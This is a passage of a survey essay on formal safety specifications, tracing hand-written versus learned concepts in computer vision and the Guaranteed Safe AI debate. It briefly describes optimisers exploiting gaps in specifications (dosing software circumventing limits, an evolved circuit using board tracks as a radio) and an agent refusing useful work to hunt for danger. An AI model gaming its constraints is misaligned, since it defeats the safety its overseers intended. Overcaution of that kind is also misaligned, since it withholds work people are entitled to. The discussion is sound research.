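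Weld and Etzioni leave the meaning of harm entirely to the user. Their primitives apply in any domain because they contain no information about what is bad, so someone has to know that files matter and that guns are dangerous. They also assume that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result, none of which is true in a hospital. They suggest another constraint, that the agent use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but enforcing it might mean examining every plan. They also considered having the agent stop people from harming themselves, but expected this to be extremely annoying because the agent does not know what other people are trying to do. It might even refuse useful work to spend all its time looking for danger.

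Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right formalisation, and called their paper a call to arms. Their main alternative was a utility function, which ranks states of the world and can express trade-offs that strict priorities cannot. It would require still more from the user, who would have to say how bad each state is.

### Human values and partial encodings

Disagreement and context, the two reasons Leech and colleagues gave for doubting a complete encoding of human values, have different logical consequences.

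A specification that combines conflicting verdicts is inconsistent. For example, some Jehovah's Witnesses regard a blood transfusion against their will as a grave wrong, even if it saves their life, while some surgeons would regard it as a rescue. Designers can avoid the contradiction by recording whose verdict each one is, with a predicate such as wrong_according_to(P, Act), but the specification then no longer settles what to do. That requires a rule about whose verdict counts, and people disagree about such rules too. In this case, many legal systems let competent adults refuse treatment, and designers can encode that law without waiting for agreement on the values behind it.

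Defining a word whose meaning depends on context again requires a list of exceptions. Cutting someone open is an injury in the street and a treatment in an operating theatre. The difference is partly consent, but an unconscious patient can be treated without it, unless she refused in advance. Each of these conditions needs another predicate. Neither reason proves that a complete encoding is impossible, and Beth's theorem allows for one, but nobody has produced it.

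The natural reply is that a safe system may not need a complete encoding. The allergy constraint protects patients without any theory of harm, just as the park rule keeps out cars whatever one thinks of roller skates. In logical terms, the designers give up the "if and only if" of the classical theory and write only sufficient conditions:

```
forbidden(X) ← allergic(X)
forbidden(X) ← refuses(X)
allowed(X) ← cleared(X), not forbidden(X)
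```

A patient who is neither forbidden nor allowed goes to a doctor. People who disagree about what harm is can still agree on all three rules.

How well this works depends on how many cases fall outside the rules. A cabinet that dispenses one drug can do only a few things wrong, and pharmacists know most of them. Weld and Etzioni's program can carry out many different commands, and its user has to foresee what each might destroy. With only the constraint about tapes, the program could erase the backup of every file still on the disk, because each file would still exist in one place.

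## Visual concepts written by hand, from line drawings to faces

Leech and colleagues chose computer vision as their example of a field where specifications are hard to write in first-order logic. People argue about what counts as harm but seldom about whether a photograph shows a face, yet "face" is still hard to define. In the early 1960s, computer vision researchers began to write down what things look like, starting with toy blocks. Each attempt worked on some kinds of image and failed on others.

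### Blocks and arches

In 1963 Lawrence Roberts wrote a program at MIT that took a photograph of blocks against a plain background, extracted the edges and matched them to three shapes he had described by hand: a cube, a wedge and a hexagonal prism. The program could stretch and join these shapes, so it could handle many block constructions, but it could not match a ball or a cup.

Adolfo Guzmán's program SEE (1968) worked out which regions of a line drawing belonged to the same block, without using stored models of shapes. It relied on rules Guzmán wrote about the junctions where lines meet. Three regions around a Y-shaped junction, for example, are probably three faces of one block. When one block partly hides another, the hidden block's edges end in T-shaped junctions, and two T's back to back suggest that the regions on either side are one surface. These rules were good guesses, but they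 failed on some arrangements of blocks.

David Huffman and Max Clowes independently replaced the guesses with geometry in 1971. They gave each line one of four labels: convex, concave, or the outer edge of a surface that hides something behind it, with two labels for the side on which that surface lies. If exactly three flat faces meet at every corner, most combinations of labels at a junction are physically impossible. A junction of two lines has 4² = 16 combinations, and each of the three kinds of junction with three lines has 4³ = 64, which makes 208 in total. Only 18 of them can occur. At a Y junction, for instance, if one line is convex, all three are. Huffman and Clowes did not use logic, but their rules translate easily into constraints:

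← y_junction(J), at(L, J), at(M, J), convex(L), not convex(M)

A line must also have the same label at both ends, so each junction restricts its neighbours. If no labelling fits, the drawing shows an impossible object, but some impossible objects can also be labelled consistently.

David Waltz extended the scheme in the early 1970s to drawings with shadows and cracks. The number of line labels rose from four to more than fifty, and the number of possible junctions from 18 to thousands. He had expected to need a long search, but deleting every junction label that no neighbour could match often left a single interpretation. His method, now called constraint propagation, remained in use after research on block drawings ended. For line drawings, it still required a clean and complete drawing of flat-sided objects, and programs that extracted lines from photographs left gaps and added false lines.

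Patrick Winston's program of 1970 is the closest of these to a symbolic learner. It learned what an arch is from a series of drawings of blocks, some of which Winston labelled as arches and others as near misses, which fail in only one respect. If the two posts touch, the construction is not an arch, so the program concluded that they must stand apart. If the top block lies on the ground, the program learned that the posts must support it. In the notation used here, the result is roughly:

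```
arch(A) ← post(A, B), post(A, C), top(A, D),
          supports(B, D), supports(C, D), not touches(B, C)
```

Winston's program learned how the parts fit together, but he supplied the predicates for blocks, support and touching. Without a predicate for curves, it could not have learned the difference between a round arch and a pointed one from any series of examples. Later ILP work on images has divided the task in the same way. In *Deeply Semantic Inductive Spatio-Temporal Learning*, Suchan, Bhatt and Schultz used existing vision algorithms to detect people and faces, and learned only their arrangement.

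### Houses and aircraft

In the 1970s Allen Hanson and Edward Riseman at the University of Massachusetts started work on VISIONS, a system for colour photographs of houses and roads. It divided a photograph into regions of similar colour and texture, then tried to name them using schemas. Each schema described one kind of object and included a procedure for finding it. For example, after finding a likely roof, the procedure for a house could search for walls below it.

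A schema for roofs was no use for finding cars, so for each new kind of object somebody had to work out which measurements identified it and in what order to take them. Bruce Draper, who had worked on the schemas, later built a system that learned such procedures from labelled images, partly to replace this slow work.

Rodney Brooks's ACRONYM, described in 1981, started from three-dimensional geometry instead. The user modeled an object with simple solids, such as a long cylinder for an aircraft's fuselage, and constrained their sizes and positions with inequalities. One set of inequalities could describe wide-bodied jets in general, and adding more could narrow the description to a Boeing 747. ACRONYM used the model to predict the outlines that should appear in an image, then searched for them in aerial photographs of airports. It identified some of the jets, but it depended on an edge finder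 that produced only rough outlines.

Aircraft suit this method because engineers have already specified their shape, which is not true of natural objects such as trees. Brooks later became a prominent critic of systems that reason over hand-built descriptions. He argued that reducing a messy scene to a few relevant facts is the hard part of intelligence, and that researchers were doing this themselves before running their programs.

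### A sketch map in first-order logic

Like VISIONS and ACRONYM, Mapsee had no logical definition of a correct answer. Mapsee was a series of programs at the University of British Columbia that interpreted hand-drawn maps. In *A Logical Framework for Depiction and Image Interpretation*, Reiter and Mackworth (1989) complained that Mapsee's knowledge was scattered through its procedures, so nobody could tell whether the programs worked correctly. They rebuilt a simplified version in first-order logic with three sets of axioms.

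The image axioms describe the marks on the map, which are either lines (called chains) or the regions between them. Predicates specify which chains meet at a T-junction, which chains cross, which chain borders which region, and which chains are closed loops.

The scene axioms describe the world. Every line in the landscape is a road, a river or a shore, and every area is land or water. In addition:

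- Rivers do not cross each other: ← river(X), river(Y), cross(X, Y).
- Shores form closed loops, and rivers never do.
- A shore has land on one side and water on the other.
- Any area beside a road or river is land.
- Every river flows into another river or into a shore.

The mapping axioms connect the two. Lines depict roads, rivers or shores, and regions depict areas. Lines that meet at a T-junction depict things that join, and lines that cross depict things that cross.

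Reiter and Mackworth define an interpretation of an image as a model of all three sets of axioms, meaning a situation where every axiom is true. They believed this was the first precise definition of the term. Their example is a map with six lines and four regions. A large closed loop contains a smaller loop. Outside the large loop, lines C3 and C4 cross and both end at the loop. Line C2 runs from C1 to C3, and C1 ends at no other line.

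With three possible labels for each line and two for each region, there are 3⁶ × 2⁴ = 11,664 ways to label the map. The axioms eliminate nearly all of them:

1. C1 flows into nothing, so it is not a river. Since it is not a loop either, it must be a road.
2. C2, C3 and C4 are not loops, so each is a road or a river, and both regions outside the large loop are land.
3. If the large loop is a road, the area just inside it is land. C3 and C4 then have no shore to flow into, so they are roads, and so is C2. The small loop is either another road or the shore of a lake.
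4. If the large loop is a shore, the area just inside it is water. The small loop borders this water, so it cannot be a road and must be the shore of an island. C3 and C4 cross, so at most one of them is a river, and C2 can be a river only if C3 is.

Six interpretations remain:

| Large loop | Small loop | C2 | C3 | C4 | Between the loops | Inside the small loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | road | road | road | road | land | land |
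| road | shore | road | road | road | land | water |
| shore | shore | road | road | road | water | land |
| shore | shore | road | road | river | water | land |
| shore | shore | road | river | road | water | land |
| shore | shore | river | river | road | water | land |

Under this definition, the answer to a question about the map is "yes" if the statement is true in all interpretations, "no" if it is false in all of them, and "possibly" otherwise. "Some road leads to a shore" is true only in the last four rows, so the answer is "possibly". A user who knows that one river in the area flows into another can add that as an axiom, which leaves only the last row.

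Finding all models of a set of axioms is usually infeasible because first-order logic is undecidable. But a map has finitely many marks, and each mark depicts exactly one thing, so "for all" ranges over a known list. The axioms then reduce to formulas without variables, which known constraint-solving methods can handle. Reiter and Mackworth proved these formulas equivalent to the original axioms, so a program that finds all the formulas' solutions is provably correct.

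This proof assumes that the program knows every line, region and junction in the image (a closed-world assumption), that every mark depicts exactly one thing, and that exactly one mark depicts each thing. Reiter and Mackworth call the last two assumptions very strong. A smudge would have to depict something real, and a road that passes under a bridge would violate the axioms because two lines depict it. They sketch how to relax the assumptions. For example, if a careless drawing leaves it unclear whether two lines meet or cross, one can write tee(c1, c2) ∨ chi(c1, c2), where chi means "cross". But the list of junctions is then no longer complete, so the simplifications that relied on a complete list fail. Reiter and Mackworth left the consequences as an open problem.

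The scene axioms have exceptions too. They make C1 a road because it ends at no other line, so they would also classify a river that runs off the edge of the paper as a road. The designers could add an exception for the edge, another for rivers that dry up in a desert, and so on, much as with the exceptions to giving a drug. The list might stay short, because mapmakers follow conventions and the program only has to handle five kinds of thing.

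The user draws the map with a mouse or on a tablet, so the computer receives each line as a list of points and can use geometry to calculate whether two lines meet. A satellite image contains no such lists, so someone would have to define in terms of pixels what makes a strip of the image a river. Reiter and Mackworth expected their framework to carry over to other drawings whose marks have agreed meanings, such as circuit diagrams.

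### Hand-written rules for faces

Face detection had to start from pixels. The task is to find every face in a picture and mark its position, without identifying the person. *Detecting Faces in Images*, a 2002 survey by Yang, Kriegman and Ahuja, covers more than 150 methods. Some use hand-written rules and others learn from examples, so the field is a good place to compare the two approaches.

Yang and Huang (1993), in *Human Face Detection in a Scene*, used three levels of rules. (This is a different Yang from the survey's.) The program first replaces each square block of pixels with its average brightness, which turns the picture into a coarse mosaic where a face is only a few cells wide. It then moves a window across the mosaic and applies rules at each position. The survey gives three of them, which amount to this:

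```
candidate(W) ← uniform_centre(W), uniform_upper_edge(W),
               centre_differs_from_upper_edge(W)
```

The centre of the face consists of four cells of roughly equal brightness, the rounded upper part is also roughly uniform, and the two parts must differ significantly in brightness. Windows that pass are examined in a finer mosaic and then tested with rules about eyes and mouths. The first step saves a lot of computation because it is quick and most windows fail it.

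On 60 test images, the system located faces in 50 and raised false alarms in 28. Yang and colleagues say such rules pose a dilemma, because strict rules miss faces that fail one of them and loose rules accept things that are not faces. The programmer also has to choose numerical thresholds for "roughly equal" and "significantly."

No level of strictness works well for these rules. Suppose a real face passes each of ten rules with probability 98%, independently of the others. It passes all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the rules miss nearly one face in five. Loosening them makes them accept more windows that don't contain a face, and a picture has far more of these than windows that do. A detector that checks every position and size in a picture of 320 by 240 pixels examines about 250,000 windows. If the rules wrongly accept one window in 100,000, they still report two or three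 false faces per picture.

Constantine Kotropoulos and Ioannis Pitas wrote rules for the simpler case of one face against a plain background. Their program adds up the brightness of each column of pixels and treats abrupt changes in the totals as the sides of the head. It does the same with rows to find the eyes, nose and mouth. In pictures from a database of 37 people, it always found the face, and it identified all the facial features in 86.5% of cases. With a cluttered background or a second person, the totals mix the brightness of the face with that of everything above, below and beside it, so the method fails.

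Other researchers had tried to avoid the dilemma by requiring only that enough of the features be present. Pawan Sinha's template compares the brightness of regions such as the eyes, cheeks and forehead, because eyes tend to be darker than cheeks in most lighting. A later version for a robot has 16 regions and 23 comparisons, 11 of them essential, and the program reports a face if enough comparisons hold. This approach resembles the prototype theory of concepts, and a counting constraint could express the rule. But people still chose the regions, the comparisons and the cut-offs.

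### Learned face detectors

Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998), in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, trained neural networks to decide whether a 20-by-20-pixel window contains a face. They collected nearly 1,050 pictures of faces and marked the eyes, nose and mouth by hand so that a program could align the faces. They then made 15 examples from each picture by randomly rotating, shifting and resizing it slightly.

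Examples of faces are easy to collect, but almost anything can be an example of a non-face. The researchers therefore let the network's mistakes select the negative examples:

1. Train the network on the faces and on 1,000 images of random noise.
2. Run it on pictures of scenery that contain no faces.
3. Add up to 250 of the windows it mistakes for faces to the negative examples.
4. Train it again and repeat.

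The scenery contained about 146 million windows, and a typical run used about 8,000 of them. The training algorithm makes the adjustments needed to exclude false alarms without losing real faces. A programmer with hand-written rules could also collect false alarms, but would have to work out a new rule to do the same.

The researchers tested several detectors on 130 pictures containing 507 faces, many against cluttered backgrounds. Their preferred version combines two networks and reports a face only if both detect one in nearly the same place. It found 86.2% of the faces and made 23 false detections, or one per 3,613,009 windows. A stricter combination found 77.9% with two false detections, and a looser one that required only one network to detect a face found 90.3% with 185. Learned detectors therefore face the same trade-off between missed faces and false detections as hand-written rules,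 but with much better results.

Paul Viola and Michael Jones made face detection fast in 2001, with a detector that processed about 15 pictures a second on an ordinary computer. Its features are differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. A learning algorithm selected about 6,000 of them from a much larger pool, using nearly 5,000 labelled faces. The detector checks the features in stages, so it can reject most windows of a picture after only a few.

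| Detector | Origin of the rules | Test | Faces found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Huang | written by hand | 60 images | faces in 50 images | in 28 images |
| Rowley and colleagues | learned from about 1,050 faces | 130 images, 507 faces | 86.2% | 23 in total |
| Viola and Jones | learned from about 5,000 faces | the same 130 images | roughly 90% | fewer than 100 in total |

The first row comes from different pictures and counts images instead of faces, so the figures for faces found are not comparable. Yang and colleagues warn against declaring a winner even among methods tested on the same images, because researchers used different training sets and criteria for a correct detection. Still, the choice of pictures can't easily explain the gap in false alarms. The 23 false detections could affect at most 23 of the 130 images, or 18%, compared with 47% for the hand-written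 rules.

The learned detectors also contain a good deal of human knowledge. Rowley and colleagues corrected the lighting, masked the corners of each window and gave some of the network's units horizontal strips as input because mouths and pairs of eyes are wide. They also added a hand-written rule that faces rarely overlap. Conversely, the first feature that Viola and Jones's algorithm selected compares the eyes with the cheeks, much as Sinha's hand-written template does. Nobody would have chosen the several thousand other features by hand and tuned a threshold for each.

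Learned detectors also had trouble with exceptions. Rowley and colleagues replaced small parts of the faces with noise and found that their networks relied most on the eyes. The detector often missed people whose glasses reflected the light, because it relied on the eyes being darker than the rest of the face and training had not corrected this. In a hand-written system, a programmer could add a rule about glasses, whereas the natural remedy for a learned detector is to train it on more pictures of people with glasses.

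### The 2012 ImageNet result

By 2012 hardly anyone was trying to define objects by hand, but researchers still designed the features their programs learned from. A typical feature summarises the directions of the edges in a small patch of an image. In that year's ImageNet competition, programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

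Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered neural networks that learned their features directly from pixels. Their error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry with designed features. Part of the gap came from additional training images, but without them the networks still had an error rate of 16.4%.

The losing entry was also a learning system, but its inputs were designed by hand. The result therefore shows that learning also did better than people at choosing what to measure. It was not a direct test of hand-written definitions, which had stopped being competitive much earlier. In 2025 and 2026, learned networks do almost all image recognition, and many can look for a new kind of object when a user names it.

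### Disagreement about why hand-written concepts lost

Some researchers blamed the particular languages used to write the concepts. Neumann and Schröder, in *How Useful Is Formal Knowledge Representation for Image Interpretation?*, defended formal logic as a way to clarify and unify vision systems. They found that the logic-based systems of their day could not generate hypotheses about what an image shows and reasoned poorly about space, but thought these abilities could be added. Better spatial reasoning would have helped with maps and houses, but Yang and Huang would still have had to work out how much darker than the forehead an eye should be.

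The form of the rules may have mattered less than whether their contents were chosen by hand or learned from data. According to Yang and colleagues, one group used C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules, to locate faces from 30 measurements of small image windows. The tree was right on 96% of 2,340 frontal pictures. This shows that a symbolic learner could find workable thresholds in data, but not that trees could cope with clutter, because the pictures had plain backgrounds.

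Another explanation is that early researchers lacked data and computing power. Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods which exploit more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge, citing computer vision as an example. The history of neural networks supports him. Researchers were already detecting faces in the early 1990s with convolutional networks, the type that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Rowley and colleagues' two networks needed more than six minutes to process one small picture on their workstation before the researchers found shortcuts.

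But this better explains why learning took so long to win than why hand-written rules failed. A faster computer does not improve a bad rule, and a million photographs help only if somebody studies them and rewrites the rule. Learning to detect faces also did not require data on the scale of ImageNet, since about 1,050 pictures and a network with 2,905 connections were enough for a useful detector.

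A third view, in line with Leech and colleagues' doubts about rules, is that visual concepts resist definition. This can't fully explain why the hand-written rules failed, because they also failed on faces that nobody would dispute. "Face" does have some unclear cases. Two research groups counted the faces in the same 23 pictures and found 149 and 155, a difference of about 4%. Some of the test pictures contain cartoon faces, which Rowley and colleagues' detector sometimes reported although it was trained only on real ones.

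In the 1960s, the philosopher Michael Polanyi used faces to illustrate that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a friend in a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi's point fits the evidence better than the idea that faces have no definition. The trained network is a finite formula, so its 2,905 numbers amount to a written definition of something close to "upright face seen from the front". People supplied the training examples, but they could not have written the definition themselves, and reading the numbers would not tell them what a face is.

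## Whether the lesson of computer vision applies to safety

People recognise a cat at a glance, but nobody managed to write a definition of one that a computer could use on photographs. People also recognise harm but haven't managed to define it, so one might conclude that hand-written safety specifications will fail as hand-written rules for vision did.

Leech and colleagues make only a small part of this argument, in their brief remark on computer vision. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) comes closer. Soares calls it "difficult if not impossible" to write by hand a criterion for recognising cats in video, and uses the same words about writing down what a superintelligent machine should value. He infers that a machine might learn values from labelled examples, as vision systems learn to recognise cats. But he has a separate reason for thinking that values are hard to write down,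 which is that people care about many things at once and a powerful machine would exploit whatever the specification left out.

The history of computer vision supports the claim about cats, though the claim about harm is shakier. Most people recognise a stabbing as harm, but they disagree about cases like the forced blood transfusion. A safety system also has to judge an action before its effects exist, whereas a cat is already in the picture. Even a doctor who would recognise the damage once it appeared may not foresee it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on diverse facts about the world.

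*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* later cited GPT-4 as evidence against the view that human values are very hard to identify. If language models recognise what people value, the parallel with computer vision is closer, because the models learned this from data rather than from a written definition.

Hand-written safety specifications may still work even if nobody can define harm. A cat recogniser must give a verdict on every picture, but a safety specification can omit a definition of harm, as the allergy constraint does.

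### Rules that may forbid too much

Let safe(X) stand for a concept that nobody can define. Designers can still look for a predicate ok(X), made of things they can measure, such that

∀X (ok(X) → safe(X))

Some safe actions may fail the test. Dalrymple and colleagues call such predicates conservative, meaning that they are meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. A cat recogniser can't be conservative in this way, because it would miss some cats if it reported only the clearest ones and would be useless if it reported every picture.

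Suppose a hospital's software proposes 1,000 doses of a painkiller, and 20 of them would be overdoses. How much a patient tolerates depends on age, weight, kidneys and other drugs in a way that nobody has written out. The hospital simply blocks every dose above a fixed limit. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Rule | Overdoses allowed (misses) | Harmless doses blocked (false alarms) | Total errors |
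|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Block doses above 80 mg | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Block doses above 50 mg | 2 | 90 | 92 |
| Block doses above 20 mg | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The 80 mg limit produces the fewest total errors, but only slightly fewer than having no rule, and it lets eight overdoses through. The ranking can change if overdoses matter more than delays. If one overdose is as bad as w blocked harmless doses, a rule's total harm is w times its misses plus its false alarms. The 50 mg limit becomes the best once w exceeds about 13, and the 20 mg limit once w exceeds 155. A rule that would be considered poor in computer vision can therefore be a good safety rule, and the software needs only one number to apply it.

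The 20 mg limit blocks about 41% of the harmless doses, and a pharmacist has to review them while patients wait in pain. This is acceptable for a painkiller, but withholding a dose of a drug that keeps someone alive can be as bad as an overdose, so a stricter limit is not necessarily safer.

Catching all 20 overdoses also does not prove that smaller doses are safe for everybody. The hospital would need pharmacological evidence for that, and it should keep looking for counterexamples. People's ability to recognise harm helps test the specification. A single patient who stops breathing after 15 mg refutes the limit, and a doctor can recognise that harm without a definition of it.

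### Measurable conditions and closed domains

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. They considered formal specifications for learned components hard to write, and suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. For example, a moving car must keep a minimum distance from any object. If the minimum is one metre, the constraint is

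← moving(T), distance(X, T, D), D < 1

where D is the distance in metres to object X at time T. The constraint doesn't mention humans, so nobody has to define one.

This constraint errs on the side of caution, since it also makes the car avoid a drifting plastic bag. But it isn't enough to make the car safe. A car can obey it and still drive past a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and a rule about crossings would have to mention pedestrians again. The sensors also still have to detect that something is there. Detecting an object is easier than identifying it, but neither kind of rule works if the sensors miss a man in a dark coat.

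Designers avoid most of these difficulties in a closed domain, where they can list everything that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building machines that provably refuse a login without the correct credentials. Such a machine receives a string of characters and either grants or refuses access, so designers can define a wrong password without learning the definition from examples. Vision researchers never had a closed domain when they worked with photographs, although the hand-drawn maps, with their five kinds of thing, came close.

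### Where safety is harder than vision

Vision researchers could score their programs because they mostly agreed on the correct answers. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) gives misinformation as a case without such agreement, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. If people disagree about whether such a photograph is misinformation, nobody can count a program's misses and false alarms.

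Safety failures are also rarer and more harmful than a misplaced box around a face. Rowley and colleagues could train their detector on thousands of its own false alarms, but a hospital cannot collect thousands of fatal overdoses. Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that after a million safe miles, a car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is weak evidence, because a car with a higher failure rate could complete a million miles by luck, just as random queries can miss a violation in a program. Dalrymple and colleagues add that other drivers may start to behave differently around such cars, which would make the earlier miles less relevant. But the scarcity of failures is not a reason to learn the specification, since a learner would lack the same examples.

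Unlike a photograph, which doesn't change to exploit a detector's mistakes, a capable system searches for ways to reach its goal. This difference worries Soares most. The numbers in the table are for ordinary proposals, of the kind that doctors might make. Suppose instead that the software chooses doses to minimise pain. With a limit of 20 mg per dose, it might give 20 mg every ten minutes. If the hospital adds a daily limit, the software might combine the drug with another painkiller that the limit doesn't cover. Soares argues that when each such patch rules out one strategy, the system takes the nearest one still allowed.

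He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser often sets the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. Even simple search can find gaps that nobody imagined. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to develop a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

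Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a measurable stand-in for harm may track harm in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises against it. They respond partly by proposing that a system should be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. A reward that can always go higher lacks this property. But a specification that can be fully satisfied doesn't remove the pressure to optimise the task itself. The dosing software can satisfy every limit and still improve its results by reducing pain further, so it keeps searching for ways to do this that the limits don't cover. The hospital would have to bound the task as well, for example by telling the software to stop once the patient reports only mild pain.

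A one-sided rule therefore has to meet a higher standard when it constrains a capable optimiser. The condition ok(X) → safe(X) must hold for every action the system can find, however unusual, and evidence from ordinary cases doesn't establish that.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* nevertheless calls for powerful AI systems to come with formal guarantees. Seshia is one of its 17 authors, as is Skalse, who wrote the ILP paper with Leech and Schoots. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

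They mainly argue that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Society demands more from other dangerous technologies. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of civil engineering helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

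Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that anyone must first write down all human values. They rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, and hand-written rules for comprehensive ones are at level 6. They also expect AI to help write specifications. A program could look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree, and people would then say which one is right in each case. People are better at recognising harm in a concrete case than at defining it. Finally, they note that most other approaches to AI safety share this difficulty, because they also need some formal statement of what a system should do.

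In their own examples, the precision of the safety specification depends heavily on the domain. For a program that translates code from one language to another, they specify that the new program must be equivalent to the old one and free of listed classes of security flaws. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". This phrase states the purpose in plain English, and the designers would still have to derive a specification from it.

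Dickson objects that nobody has a proof of this kind for any machine operating in the physical world. Engineers did verify software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the rover would land. He then considers a proposed guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will not produce anything harmful. Proving this would require designers to specify fully what counts as harm and predict what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell.

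### Replies and narrower aims

Some of Dickson's readers thought he had attacked a broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote about synthesisers that cannot make "certain pathogens". Designers could specify these pathogens with a list, but the list wouldn't cover a virus that nobody has seen before.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, argues that a model can leave many details open as long as everything it states is true. Ammann's example is a test to guarantee that a new virus cannot infect people. Scientists would pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. They would need to model only a tiny patch of membrane, not a body. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anybody. The test would also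 forbid some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

This is a one-sided specification for the kind of case that Dickson thought hopeless. Ammann concedes that the larger defence system she would build around it is beyond current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is more dismissive in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the advances in microbiology that such proposals require to a thousand years of progress. The specification also has a gap. The test is sufficient for "does not infect", but Dickson also mentioned DNA inserted directly into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Such DNA doesn't need a viral protein to get in, so it could pass the test and still do harm.

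The same gap appears in software, where designers can know every detail of their own program. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that a program can be proved never to run two motors in opposite directions at once. He then asks how anyone would specify that its innocent-looking messages never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To write that specification, the designers would first have to know all the ways that things outside their program can fail.

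Steve Omohundro, also one of the 17, describes a narrower goal in the same discussion, which is to protect infrastructure from attack, for instance by proving that no adversary of a specified class can make a system leak its cryptographic keys. The specification then covers the system that might be attacked rather than the programs that might attack it. The owner of the database server can say what the server must never do, whereas the people who write programs that might contact it cannot. But this approach protects only what somebody has specified and rebuilt, and another commenter objected that a hostile AI could act outside that infrastructure.

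Ammann also concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains instead, but she also wants to use it to contain systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how she would write a specification that forbids such exploitation, or else what share of valuable work would remain if people used these systems only for tasks with formally checkable answers. She couldn't model a specification against exploitation on the painkiller limit, because there is no known quantity of persuasion to cap.

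The largest public attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed for the British research agency ARIA. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than he had expected. He said the leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations and water systems.

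Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new aims in May 2026. According to her thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was originally meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. She now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme puts cybersecurity first. Difficulty in writing specifications was not a reason for the change, so the change doesn't vindicate Dickson. But it moves the programme to a domain where his objections are weakest. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had already shown that verified software components could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

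Ammann expects specifications to matter more as AI systems take over the search for proofs. A small, trusted program can check a proof, but people have to judge whether the specification matches what they meant. The programme therefore also funds work on tools that draw out people's unstated requirements and show them awkward cases, and on ways for those affected to decide which risks are acceptable.

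A specification in the thesis can be an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. For a firewall, "harmful" could mean that a message without the right key gets through. Ammann also lists robots in human environments as a possible application, but somebody would still have to define "harmful" for them.

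## The labour of writing background knowledge and its cost to the learner

A pharmacist could write the allergy constraint in a minute, but the learner also needs predicates that describe patients, facts about each patient and limits on which rules to consider. People usually write all of these by hand. According to Cropper and Dumančić, a learner cannot express the right rule if it has too little background knowledge, but too much gives it more rules than it can search.

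### A missing predicate

Their example of too little knowledge is a program that returns the last letter of a word, learned from examples such as "machine" and e. The user supplies three predicates. empty(A) means that A has no letters, head(A, B) means that B is the first letter of A, and tail(A, B) means that B is what remains of A without its first letter. From these a learner can build two rules that work for words of any length:

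```
last(Word, Letter) ← head(Word, Letter), tail(Word, Rest), empty(Rest)
last(Word, Letter) ← tail(Word, Rest), last(Rest, Letter)
```

If the user forgets to supply tail, no general rule for finding a word's last letter exists. The words "at" and "an" end in different letters, but the learner cannot tell them apart using only head and empty, because both begin with "a" and neither is empty. More examples would not help, just as they could not teach a learner about consent when the hospital's record left it out.

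Some systems can invent predicates. Given the predicates head and tail, Metagol can learn to return the third letter of a word by first inventing a predicate that removes the first two letters, which it defines using tail. Such invention saves people from writing helper predicates, but it cannot supply information that the existing predicates lack.

### Too many predicates

Suppose every rule has four conditions, each with a different predicate. A user who supplies 10 predicates gives the learner 210 sets of four to consider. With 100 predicates there are 3,921,225.

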